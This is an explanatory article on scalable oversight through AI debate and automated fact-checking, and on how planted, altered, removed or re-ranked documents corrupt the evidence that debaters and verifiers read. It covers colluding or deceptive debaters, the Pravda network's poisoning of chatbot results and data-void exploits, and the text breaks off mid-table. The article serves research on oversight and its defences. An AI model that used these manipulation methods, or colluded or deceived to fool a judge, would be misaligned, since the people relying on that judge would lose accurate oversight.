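# Debate and AI fact-checking when someone manipulates the evidence

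## How AI-assisted judging with retrieved evidence works

Scalable oversight covers the methods by which a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, supervises AI systems whose work it could not fully check alone. Debate is the leading protocol of this kind, according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and the judge decides between them. Automated fact-checking grew out of efforts against misinformation, but the job is similar. A verifier, a model or program, reads documents about a claim and then labels the claim. Both often rely on documents retrieved by a search, and both can fail if someone has tampered with those documents.

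### Why a weak judge might still catch a strong liar

Developers commonly train AI models by having people rate the outputs and rewarding those rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, describes a case where they can't. An AI writes a legal contract of several thousand pages, and even an expert lawyer would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted. A second AI, trained to find flaws in contracts, would only have to point to a few bad lines, which a lawyer could check quickly.

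Of course the second AI could be wrong, or could make up a flaw. So let the first AI reply, and let the second reply to that. Carry on in this way and the result is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Their basic game goes like this:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
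4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, going by who said the most useful true things.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent plays to win.

Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, a lying agent will tend to lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training agents to win will push them towards honesty. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in any given setting is a question for experiment.

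"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They don't need to list every consideration about every destination. All the possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path through it until it reaches something the judge can settle. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who watches two Go professionals play can infer that the winner is probably the better player, even if the amateur could not have judged a single move.

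The argument holds only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can recognise it once someone points it out.

### Debate, consultancy and direct judging

In the 2018 game, the agents choose their own answers and may agree. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, so that one debater has to defend the wrong answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The judge first recorded how probable each of the two answers seemed. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then the judge and the debaters took turns until the judge chose to stop. A debater's turn could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story, which the software marked as verbatim. Each extra round slightly lowered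 the judge's score, because an endless debate would eventually reveal the whole story.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a different version, which gave each debater three turns and asked for no more than 100 words in each. The debaters had no secret text. The gap between debater and judge came from using a more capable model to debate and laypeople or weaker models to judge.

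In consultancy, a single AI, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer without an opponent, and the judge questions it before deciding. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst-case version of training on human ratings, in which one system tries to persuade a person who cannot tell whether it is right. They gave the consultant twice as much space as a single debater so that the judge would read the same amount of argument per round as in a debate. The difference in accuracy between the two protocols therefore gives some indication of the value of having an opponent.

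In direct judging, the judge sees the question and the possible answers and picks one without hearing from an advocate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, treat this as a baseline rather than a form of oversight because no stronger model helps the judge. When a question comes with a source article, they run direct judging once without the article, to measure how well the judge does by guessing and using prior knowledge, and once with the whole article, to measure how well the judge does with full access to the evidence.

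Making an AI defend an answer it would not have chosen is somewhat artificial, and some newer set-ups drop the requirement. In open consultancy, the consultant picks its own answer. In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, one debater picks its answer and the other argues the opposite side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), both parties give their own views. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it.

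In experiments with a story or an article, the experimenter supplies the text and nobody has reason to doubt it. A debate about a live factual question has no such text. Irving and colleagues anticipated questions that depend on far more material than a judge could read, up to the whole internet, and had the agents reveal small pieces of it, such as part of a web page. Somebody still has to find the right page, and fact-checking researchers have spent years building systems to do that.

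### From a claim to a label

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic fact-checker as having two parts. A retriever takes a claim and a body of documents and returns the K documents that look most relevant. A verifier then reads the claim with those K documents and labels the claim as supported, refuted, or lacking enough information.

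For each query, the search returns a handful of documents, called the retrieved set, from the evidence pool, which is every document it could return. The verifier reads only the retrieved set. AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that He, Li and colleagues (2025) use in *Debating Truth*, offers a pool drawn from about 1,000 online sources for each claim. The number of documents retrieved, K, is more often around 5, 10 or 20.

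Fuller systems add steps around these two parts, starting with splitting the claim. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) gives the example of a sentence about a sumo wrestler whose career began in 1989 and ended in 2011 because he fixed matches. The sentence makes several claims, and some could be true while others are false. The paper's system discards any claim that evidence couldn't settle, such as an opinion, and then writes search queries for the rest.

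The system next ranks the documents, often in a fast stage followed by a slow one. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), an entry to a fact-checking competition, splits each claim into three parts and fetches 50 documents for each part with a quick word-matching method. A slower model then reads each document alongside the query and scores it again. The system keeps one to three documents per part, so the verifier reads at most nine of up to 150.

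The labels vary too. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six, from true through half true to false, plus "uncertain" for evidence that is thin or badly conflicting. The sequence isn't always linear either. Usmanova and colleagues point to newer systems in which a verifier with low confidence can request another search, which gives it some control over what it reads.

### What "most relevant" means to a retriever

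Older retrievers match words. They give a document a higher score if it contains words from the query, and rare words count for more than common ones. The popular BM25 formula also corrects for document length.

Dense retrievers compare texts using numerical stand-ins for their meaning. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) uses one trained model to turn each passage into a list of numbers and another to turn the question into a list of the same length. The similarity of the two is their dot product, found by multiplying the lists position by position and adding up the results. Real lists have hundreds of entries, but a simple example needs only two. If the question becomes (0.8, 0.6) and three passages become (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dot products are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60. A system that keeps two passages would drop the third. Many systems use cosine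 similarity, which is the dot product after scaling each list to a magnitude of one. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) defines the retrieved set as the k items with the highest cosine similarity.

The retrieval score doesn't measure whether a passage is true. A report that a bridge closed in 2019 and a copy with the year changed to 2017 share almost all their words, so a retriever is likely to score them about equally for the question "When did the bridge close?"

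### One claim in a fact-checker and in a debate

An invented example is the claim that the town of Halvern banned lorries from its old bridge in 2019 because inspectors had found cracks in the cables. In this example, the claim is true and every document in the pool is genuine. The pool includes a 2018 inspection report that describes the cracks, the council's 2019 order citing that report, local news coverage, and a 2016 article about residents who wanted the lorries gone because of the noise.

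In a fact-checker the verifier does the judging.

| Step | What happens | What the verifier sees | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the claim | Two parts: the town banned lorries in 2019, and cracks were the reason | The claim and its parts | The parts add up to the original claim |
| Write queries | One search about the ban, one about the reason | The queries, at most | The wording does not favour one answer |
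| Rank documents | The retriever scores the pool | Nothing | The pool contains the documents that matter |
| Keep the top few | The order, a news story and the 2016 article survive | Three documents | Nothing below the cut would change the verdict |
| Read them | The order blames cracks, the old article mentions noise | The text, perhaps with source and date | The documents are authentic and accurate |
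| Give a label | "Supported" | The claim beside the evidence | Everything above |

Whoever receives the label sees less still: one word and perhaps a short justification.

In a debate on the same question, Ann argues that the council acted because of the cracks, and Ben has to argue that it acted because of the noise. Both can search the pool. The judge has never heard of Halvern, at first sees only the two answers, and trusts that one of them is right.

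Ann opens by quoting the council's order, and Ben by quoting the residents' complaints. The judge sees the two arguments and the two short quotations, and trusts that each quotation matches its document and that each document is genuine. In the next round, Ann points out that Ben's article is three years older than the ban. Ben suggests that the cracks were a pretext. Ann then quotes the inspection report, which engineers wrote the year before the council acted. The judge can compare the dates without knowing anything about cables, and Ben has no document to counter the report, so the judge finds for Ann.

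That verdict depends heavily on Ben's failure to produce anything better. The judge has not searched the pool, and assumes that Ben would have found and used any document in it that damaged Ann's case. Irving and colleagues rely on the same reasoning in a game about a hidden photograph, where each debater may reveal a single pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so his decision not to counts as an admission that she told the truth.

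When a single model checks a claim, no other model can point out that an article is out of date. In a real case from He and colleagues, a single-model fact-checking system rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. It relied on a 2008 figure of 36%, although the search had also returned a recent document with the 52% figure. Their remedy, DebateCV, combines debate with evidence retrieval. One debater supports the claim and another attacks it, both using the same retrieved documents, and a moderator gives the verdict.

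That arrangement is sensible when the documents are sound, because the debaters can correct each other's reading of them. But suppose someone with a stake in the verdict has planted, altered, removed or promoted documents in Halvern's pool, making it a manipulated pool. The inspection report is missing, and the council's order now gives noise as the reason. The fact-checker follows every step correctly and still labels a true claim "refuted". In the debate, Ben quotes the altered order word for word, and a check of the quotation finds an exact match. Ann may well suspect that something is wrong, but she can't quote the missing report, and the judge will treat her silence as it treated Ben's earlier.

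A few false documents can be enough to manipulate the evidence. Three in a pool of 1,000 make up only 0.3% of the pool, but if all three are among the five retrieved, they make up 60% of what the debaters read.

Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that debate works only if the material the agents reveal cannot be a lie. Two people cannot usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin. Retrieved documents, however, can be falsified. Debate depends on an honest debater being able to show the judge where the other side is wrong. It is unclear how useful debate is when both debaters may be reading the same falsified documents, since the honest one may have nothing true to cite.

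## Identifying who can change the evidence and how

Somebody took the inspection report out of Halvern's pool and rewrote the council's order. If Ben did it, Ann has a strong reason to expose the fraud, and might get the original order from the council. If a haulage company did it, Ben may believe the rewritten order is genuine. If Ann and Ben are working together, neither will mention it. A defence that works in one case can be useless in another. Anyone who sets up a protocol should therefore first write down what an adversary could do to the documents, who that adversary might be, and when the change could happen.

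### What an adversary can do to the documents

The simplest way to change the evidence is to add documents. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that answer from retrieved documents, describes the realistic adversary as one who can insert documents but can't read or delete the others. Inserting documents takes very little access. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that anyone who can edit a shared wiki can do it.

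An adversary can also add the same falsehood many times. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) describes a study by the British think tank Demos of a sanctioned Russian influence operation. Five AI models cited the operation's content through 437 different links on a web of related sites. A judge who treated each link as a separate source would have counted the same source many times.

Altering a document usually takes more access than planting one. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) considers an adversary who rewrites passages after the search returns them but before the model reads them, for instance by breaking into the cache in between. This adversary cannot control which passages the search returns. A planted document, by contrast, has no effect until a search returns it.

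Removing documents from other people's websites is hard, but documents can also be missing without an adversary. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites a finding that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages. State media outlets mostly leave theirs open. A debater that searches the web can't use the blocked articles as evidence.

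Changing a document's rank can have the same effect as adding or removing it. If the verifier reads only the top five documents, pushing a true one from fifth place to sixth hides it. Companies sell a legal form of this manipulation, called generative engine optimisation, which makes a client's pages more likely to appear in AI answers. Miller counts more than 50 such companies. How much an adversary can achieve depends partly on how much they know about the retriever's scoring method.

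Finally, someone can choose which documents to show. Debaters do this all the time, and it is a legitimate way to argue a case. It becomes manipulation when the selection misleads the judge, even if every document is genuine.

### Who could expose it

One debater might have these powers because it helped write the disputed records or has permission to edit the pool. Two debaters might collude, which breaks the assumption that each is trying to win. An outsider is anyone else with a stake in the verdict, such as a company or a government. The outsider may not know that a debate is taking place.

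The table shows whether the opposing debater could in principle expose the manipulation in each combination. When an outsider is responsible, the "opposing" debater is the one whose case the manipulation damages.

| Power | Held by one debater | Held by both debaters in collusion | Held by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add documents | Yes, by citing true documents that contradict them | No. Someone else has to trace where they came from | Yes, if the debater realises they are false and can find true ones |
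| Alter documents | Yes, if an original copy survives | No. Someone else has to compare copies | Yes, if an original survives and the debater thinks to look for it |
| Remove documents | Only if the opponent knows what is missing and can show that it existed | No. The judge may never learn of the gap | Only if the debater knows what is missing and can show that it existed |
| Change their rank | Yes, if the opponent can run its own searches | No. The judge would have to search | Yes, if the debater can search further down or elsewhere |
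| Choose which to show | Yes, by showing the others | No. The judge would have to read the pool | Only if the debaters can use a search that the outsider does not control |

Debate works best against a dishonest debater who shows only some of the documents, because the opponent can show the rest. It works much less well when someone removes a document, especially if the honest debater never knew it existed.

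An outsider's changes are harder to catch than they may appear from the table. The honest debater has a motive to expose them but no reason to suspect them, and the other debater may be just as deceived. Some protocols, such as DebateCV, also give both debaters the same fixed set of documents, so if an outsider has changed the search rankings, neither debater can run another search to find documents that were pushed down.

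If the debaters collude, debate protects the judge no better than relying on a single dishonest consultant. It may protect the judge less, because the judge takes the second debater's silence as agreement.

### When the change happens

Before the models are trained, an adversary can publish material that developers later collect. In some languages this would take little effort. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. There is also some evidence that such material affects models' answers. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers writing in *Nature* found that models responded more favourably about China's government when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

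A falsehood learned in training is a problem for debate because it may never appear as a document that an opponent could challenge. If both debaters and the judge learned from similar web pages, all three may believe it. Developers can try to keep such material out of the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, dropped websites under EU sanctions.

Training can also help counter an adversary who changes the evidence afterward. A model that was trained on Halvern's inspection report may retain its contents after someone deletes it from the pool. The judge cannot check the model's memory, but that memory gives the honest debater a reason to look for a copy.

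Changes made after training but before the dispute remain in the pool. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that material planted at this point can affect one query after another, but the adversary has to guess what people will ask. Once a dispute is under way, the adversary knows the question and can respond to the arguments. For example, a debater could put up a web page between rounds and then cite it. Late changes leave a clue because the document is newer than the dispute, but this only helps if someone keeps a trustworthy record of dates.

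### Known weaknesses and how many have defences

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) collects 53 attacks from the research literature. Of these, 38 change only the claim. For instance, one retriever found 90% of the relevant documents for the original claims, but only 72.2% when the claims were reworded in chatty language. Another 13 attacks tamper with the evidence. The remaining two use pairs of claims and evidence built to expose models that learned shortcuts from their training data.

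Only 13 of the 53 attacks have a published defence. Of the 13 evidence attacks, which matter most here, two do.

These evidence attacks cover much of the range above. Some add articles that a language model invented. Others rewrite a true document so that it supports the wrong verdict, or insert characters that confuse a model but look normal to a person. Some delete the one phrase that decided the verdict. One pushes useful articles down the search results by adding others that are on topic but neither support nor refute the claim.

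Only two of the evidence attacks have defences, this crowding and the dropping of phrases, and those defences may not fully solve the problem. To counter dropped phrases, researchers trained models to recognise when the remaining evidence no longer settles the claim. This improved the models' scores by up to 16.83 points, but they noticed some gaps much more easily than others. They were best at spotting a missing date and worst at spotting a missing adverbial phrase, such as one that says how or under what conditions something happened.

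I would be wrong to read the count as a measure of danger.

Liu and colleagues counted published techniques, so their counts reflect what researchers chose to try. An attack without a published defence may be rare in practice or easy to stop. Many of the tests also used older and smaller models than today's. However, fact-checking models were especially vulnerable when the pool held no competing evidence, and that finding applies well to live search.

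### The Pravda network

The best-known case from public search is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites based in Moscow. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It put out about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aiming at chatbots more than at human readers, a tactic now known as LLM grooming. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documented links to the network's pages in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users add to misleading posts.

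In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. The audit, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), tested whether the chatbots repeated false claims from a Moscow-based network. They repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2%, and gave no clear answer in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

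A month later, researchers in Manchester and Bern got a far lower number. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each chatbot every question four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and just four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

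Their questions came in three groups, with very different results:

| Questions | Example | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three on widely debunked claims | "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Five on details found only in Pravda stories | "Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian Iskander missile?" | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

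Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the problem comes mostly from data voids, which are topics with few reliable documents. The chatbot finds reputable outlets if they have covered a claim, but it finds Pravda if no other outlet has. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false.

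Some of this criticism is stronger than the rest. NewsGuard tried to keep the two apart by giving debunking a separate category in its breakdown. Outsiders can't check how well it did so without the full coding rules. The choice of questions also can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the rate on those questions would have been 13%, well below 33%. The rest must come from something else, perhaps the six other chatbots in NewsGuard's audit, the false stories that Alyukov and colleagues left out, or how each team judged the answers.

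The data-void explanation fits the links better than it fits the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, based on the paper's percentages, but never linked to a Pravda site. It could have retrieved such pages without citing them, learned the claims in training, or made a mistake. The paper acknowledges that it can't rule out a mistake.

Grooming and data voids are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps whether or not it aims at them. The dispute matters more for working out what Russia is trying to do than for running a debate, where the organizer needs to know how often a false document will reach the debaters and what they will do with it.

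### Topics with few reliable documents

Measurements from 2026 differ just as widely, and coverage seems to be a large part of the reason. In July, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked one neutral question about each story and one that assumed it was true. The stories had circulated widely, and NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of each one. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Ordinary search results failed to challenge them more often than the chatbots did.

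*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70% of answers on these topics, and Mistral Large in 71%. One question was whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye in Ukraine, which it had not. Claude repeated the Russian defence ministry's announcement but added that it could find no independent confirmation. Over eight attempts, Mistral sometimes said there was no evidence and sometimes stated the capture as fact.

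The 70% includes answers like Claude's, which would be quite useful to a careful judge. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers. The two studies used different chatbots and counted different things, so the gap between their results is only suggestive.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, because the researchers created the gaps themselves. They set up 56 topics with little or no reliable coverage, published one page on each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page turned up in 31% of answers, and in 42.3% when it was on a website that was well established or that the researchers had submitted to search engines. The chatbots attached a warning to only 26.8% of the planted content that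 they used or cited, and asking in a sceptical tone made little difference. The 31% and 42.3% figures measure how often the content appeared, not how often the chatbots endorsed it. The experiment also assumed that the user was already searching for the right words.

Guerra and colleagues use an existing classification of how such gaps arise. News can break before reliable reports exist. Someone can coin a term that nobody else has written about, or take over an old term that reliable sources have stopped using. Some questions are so loaded that reputable sources never address them in those words. Two phrases for the same thing can also lead to separate sets of documents. In 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned different material with different political leanings. In a debate, whoever words the search query therefore has some control over the evidence,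 even without changing any documents.

Results also depend on how a system handles a lack of evidence. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in a separate series of NewsGuard tests on news topics, the share of answers with false information rose from 18% to 35% in a year. Over the same period, the chatbots went from often declining to answer to answering every time. Some fact-checkers can return "not enough information", an option that a debate between two fixed answers lacks.

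Blocking known bad sites isn't enough either. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in the search results for only one of 34 answers, down from 30. Claude still agreed with the false claims about as often as before, although 34 answers are too few to conclude much from.

Many questions that call for scalable oversight are probably data voids too. If a debate concerns whether a company ran an unpublished safety test properly, the company may have written every document on the subject. It is therefore worth finding out how many sources are independent of the people with a stake in the answer before choosing a protocol.

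## Choosing a protocol: what debate adds when the evidence is sound

Even when nobody has tampered with Halvern's documents, a debate takes more time and computing than questioning one AI, and much more than letting the judge decide alone. Its verdicts should therefore be more accurate. If they aren't, the organiser could use one of those simpler methods instead. The size of the improvement also matters for measuring the effect of an attack. If debate raises a judge's accuracy from 60% to 75% on sound documents, a manipulated pool that brings it back to 60% has cancelled the whole benefit.

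Experiments since 2023 differ on how much debate helps, and much of the difference comes from what the judge could read.

### Stories the judge couldn't read

Two experiments in 2022 gave human debaters one or two turns each to argue about a story. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues got better results with longer debates. Most of their participants were students on New York University's debate team. The judges, who saw only the arguments and short quotations, chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

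The study didn't include direct judging, but the judges' first guesses are nearly as good a baseline. In 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so on their own the judges would have done little better than chance. The researchers estimate that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

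Debates were also shorter, at 68% of the length of consultancies, and they revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, against 5.8%). Consultants quoted more text per round, yet their judges made more mistakes. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it, even without a quotation, whereas a consultant's claim has only quotations to support it. The Halvern judge also treated an opponent's silence as evidence. That inference worked in the study's debates because the opponent had read the whole story.

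In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debates, 46% of wrong verdicts happened because the honest debater hadn't used important evidence from the story, and 33% because the judge stopped too soon, either after a single round or right after switching sides. Each percentage is based on only about 25 wrong verdicts. Still, stopping too soon is easy to prevent, and the researchers suggest making judges wait for at least one more round.

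When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. They reached the right answer 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. Consultancy can therefore look adequate until the consultant gets better at deception.

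Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this trend with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), again using stories hidden from the judge. Greater persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debate but less accurate in consultancy. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy with debate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better than with consultancy. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, which needs methods that keep working as AI systems improve.

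### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results held more widely. They used nine sets of questions and four models of differing strength as judges. In the main tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro served as both debater and consultant. On three of the question sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge had the same material as the debaters.

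Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets, but it did not always beat direct judging. With a hidden article, every judge except the weakest did better after a debate than alone. With nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little on the text questions, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gained too little to rule out chance. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without the debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, though the debaters were no stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro. As Khan and colleagues had found, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but this time the effect was smaller and appeared mainly on the questions with a hidden article.

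The likely explanation is that a debate gives the judge the relevant parts of an article they haven't seen. Elasky and colleagues similarly took the earlier studies as a sign that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from verifying it better. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, even weak judges did best when they read the whole article.

The first question is whether the judge could read the evidence directly. Halvern's four documents would take a few minutes to read, so a debate about them would waste effort. Debate becomes worthwhile when the pool holds a thousand documents, or when the judge would need help to understand them.

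Consultancy is also a fairly weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. They also compared open versions of both protocols, in which the AI picked its own answer. On the questions with an article, it picked correctly 88% of the time, and judges scored higher with open consultancy than with open debate, mostly because they tended to agree with the consultant. When the AI had picked wrongly, judges did far better with open debate. An organiser who cares only about average accuracy might reasonably choose consultancy for an AI that is nearly always right. But oversight is meant to catch the cases where the AI is wrong, so I would give those more weight.

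### Debates that cite web pages

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to a debate over retrieved documents. It used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks.

GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were 68 Americans. Half had mainstream views about the pandemic, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each judge said whether a claim was true, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and then answered again.

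| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate led by about 10 points overall. Among sceptical judges it led by 4.7 points, and a gap that large would occur about one time in five even if the protocols were equally good. A revised version of the paper adds climate claims, on which debate led by only 3.8 points.

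Consultancy did most of its damage when a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of those judges still had the right answer at the end. Consultancy also left judges overconfident. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, when always stating 50% confidence would have scored 0.25.

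This experiment deliberately used evidence that was only partly sound. For each claim, the researchers collected the top 15 Google results and built a pool that mixed accurate pages supporting the true version of the claim with misinformation supporting the false one. Accurate pages were easy to find, but the researchers often had to search unreliable sites or go further down the results to find misinformation.

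GPT-4o then expanded the short search excerpts to give the debaters enough to cite. The researchers took care to keep the expanded text faithful, but part of what the debaters read was still written by a model, and the judges could not compare it with the original pages because they saw no sources.

The 70.1% is therefore a poor baseline for sound evidence. It is more useful as an early result from a pool that contained false documents, although the paper doesn't report what proportion were false. All the misinformation helped one side, and the honest side had accurate pages to cite against it.

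How the researchers chose judges also favours debate. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful as a group and already had some practice. Comparing each group with its own starting accuracy reduces debate's lead from 10 points to about 8. Even 8 points may overstate debate's advantage, since careful judges may benefit more from a debate.

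AI judges went through no such selection, and they too did better with debate. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, reached 70.7% accuracy with debate, 19 points higher than with consultancy. GPT-4o reached 69.8%, about the same as the human judges. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of one of the human judges and let the debaters see this information.

### People and models as judges

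Carro and colleagues used no documents. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to mean anything. The questions had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and 57.6% is not impressive. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%, so some of its improvement might have occurred if the judges had simply guessed again.

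There are simple ways to get more accurate answers from human judges. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of several people who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by each person's confidence were right 65.3%. Discussing the debate as a group added nothing to what people had concluded on their own. Choosing good judges also helps. In Michael and colleagues' study, every judge in the top half got at least 90% of the debates right.

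By contrast, without instructions about what to believe, most of Carro and colleagues' AI judges were right at least 84% of the time before reading the debate. After reading it, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Two Gemini models and GPT-4o hardly changed. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

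The people started out knowing far fewer of the answers than the models did, so their larger gains from the debates don't show that models can't learn from them. A judge that already knows most of the answers has little to gain from hearing the arguments, and can become much less accurate if a persuasive advocate argues for the wrong side.

The researchers partly dealt with this by instructing models to hold false beliefs, but the results were still mixed. Among judges with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These figures may partly measure how faithfully each model followed the instruction. All of these judges are well behind the best current models, but scalable oversight assumes a judge weaker than the debaters.

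An organiser who wants to use a model as the judge should probably test that model first, because results for one judge are a poor guide to results for another.

### When one critique is enough

Developers may also want a weak model to label a stronger model's answers as correct or incorrect, so they can use the labels as rewards in training. Early results were discouraging. In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (February 2026), Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the answers, with no arguments, worked as well as either protocol or better.

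Their follow-up in May, with Goyal, was more positive. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program can check. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer. In consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic, a fairer comparison than forcing it to argue for one it would rate as wrong.

Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which penalizes approving everything. For each label, "correct" or "incorrect", the F1 score combines precision (P), the share of answers given the label that deserve it, with recall (R), the share of answers deserving the label that get it. The formula is 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores. If 80 of 100 answers are correct and a judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 80%. Its F1 is about 0.89 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is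 only about 0.44.

The last two columns in the table show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer for itself. These figures come from a review of the judges' reasoning.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
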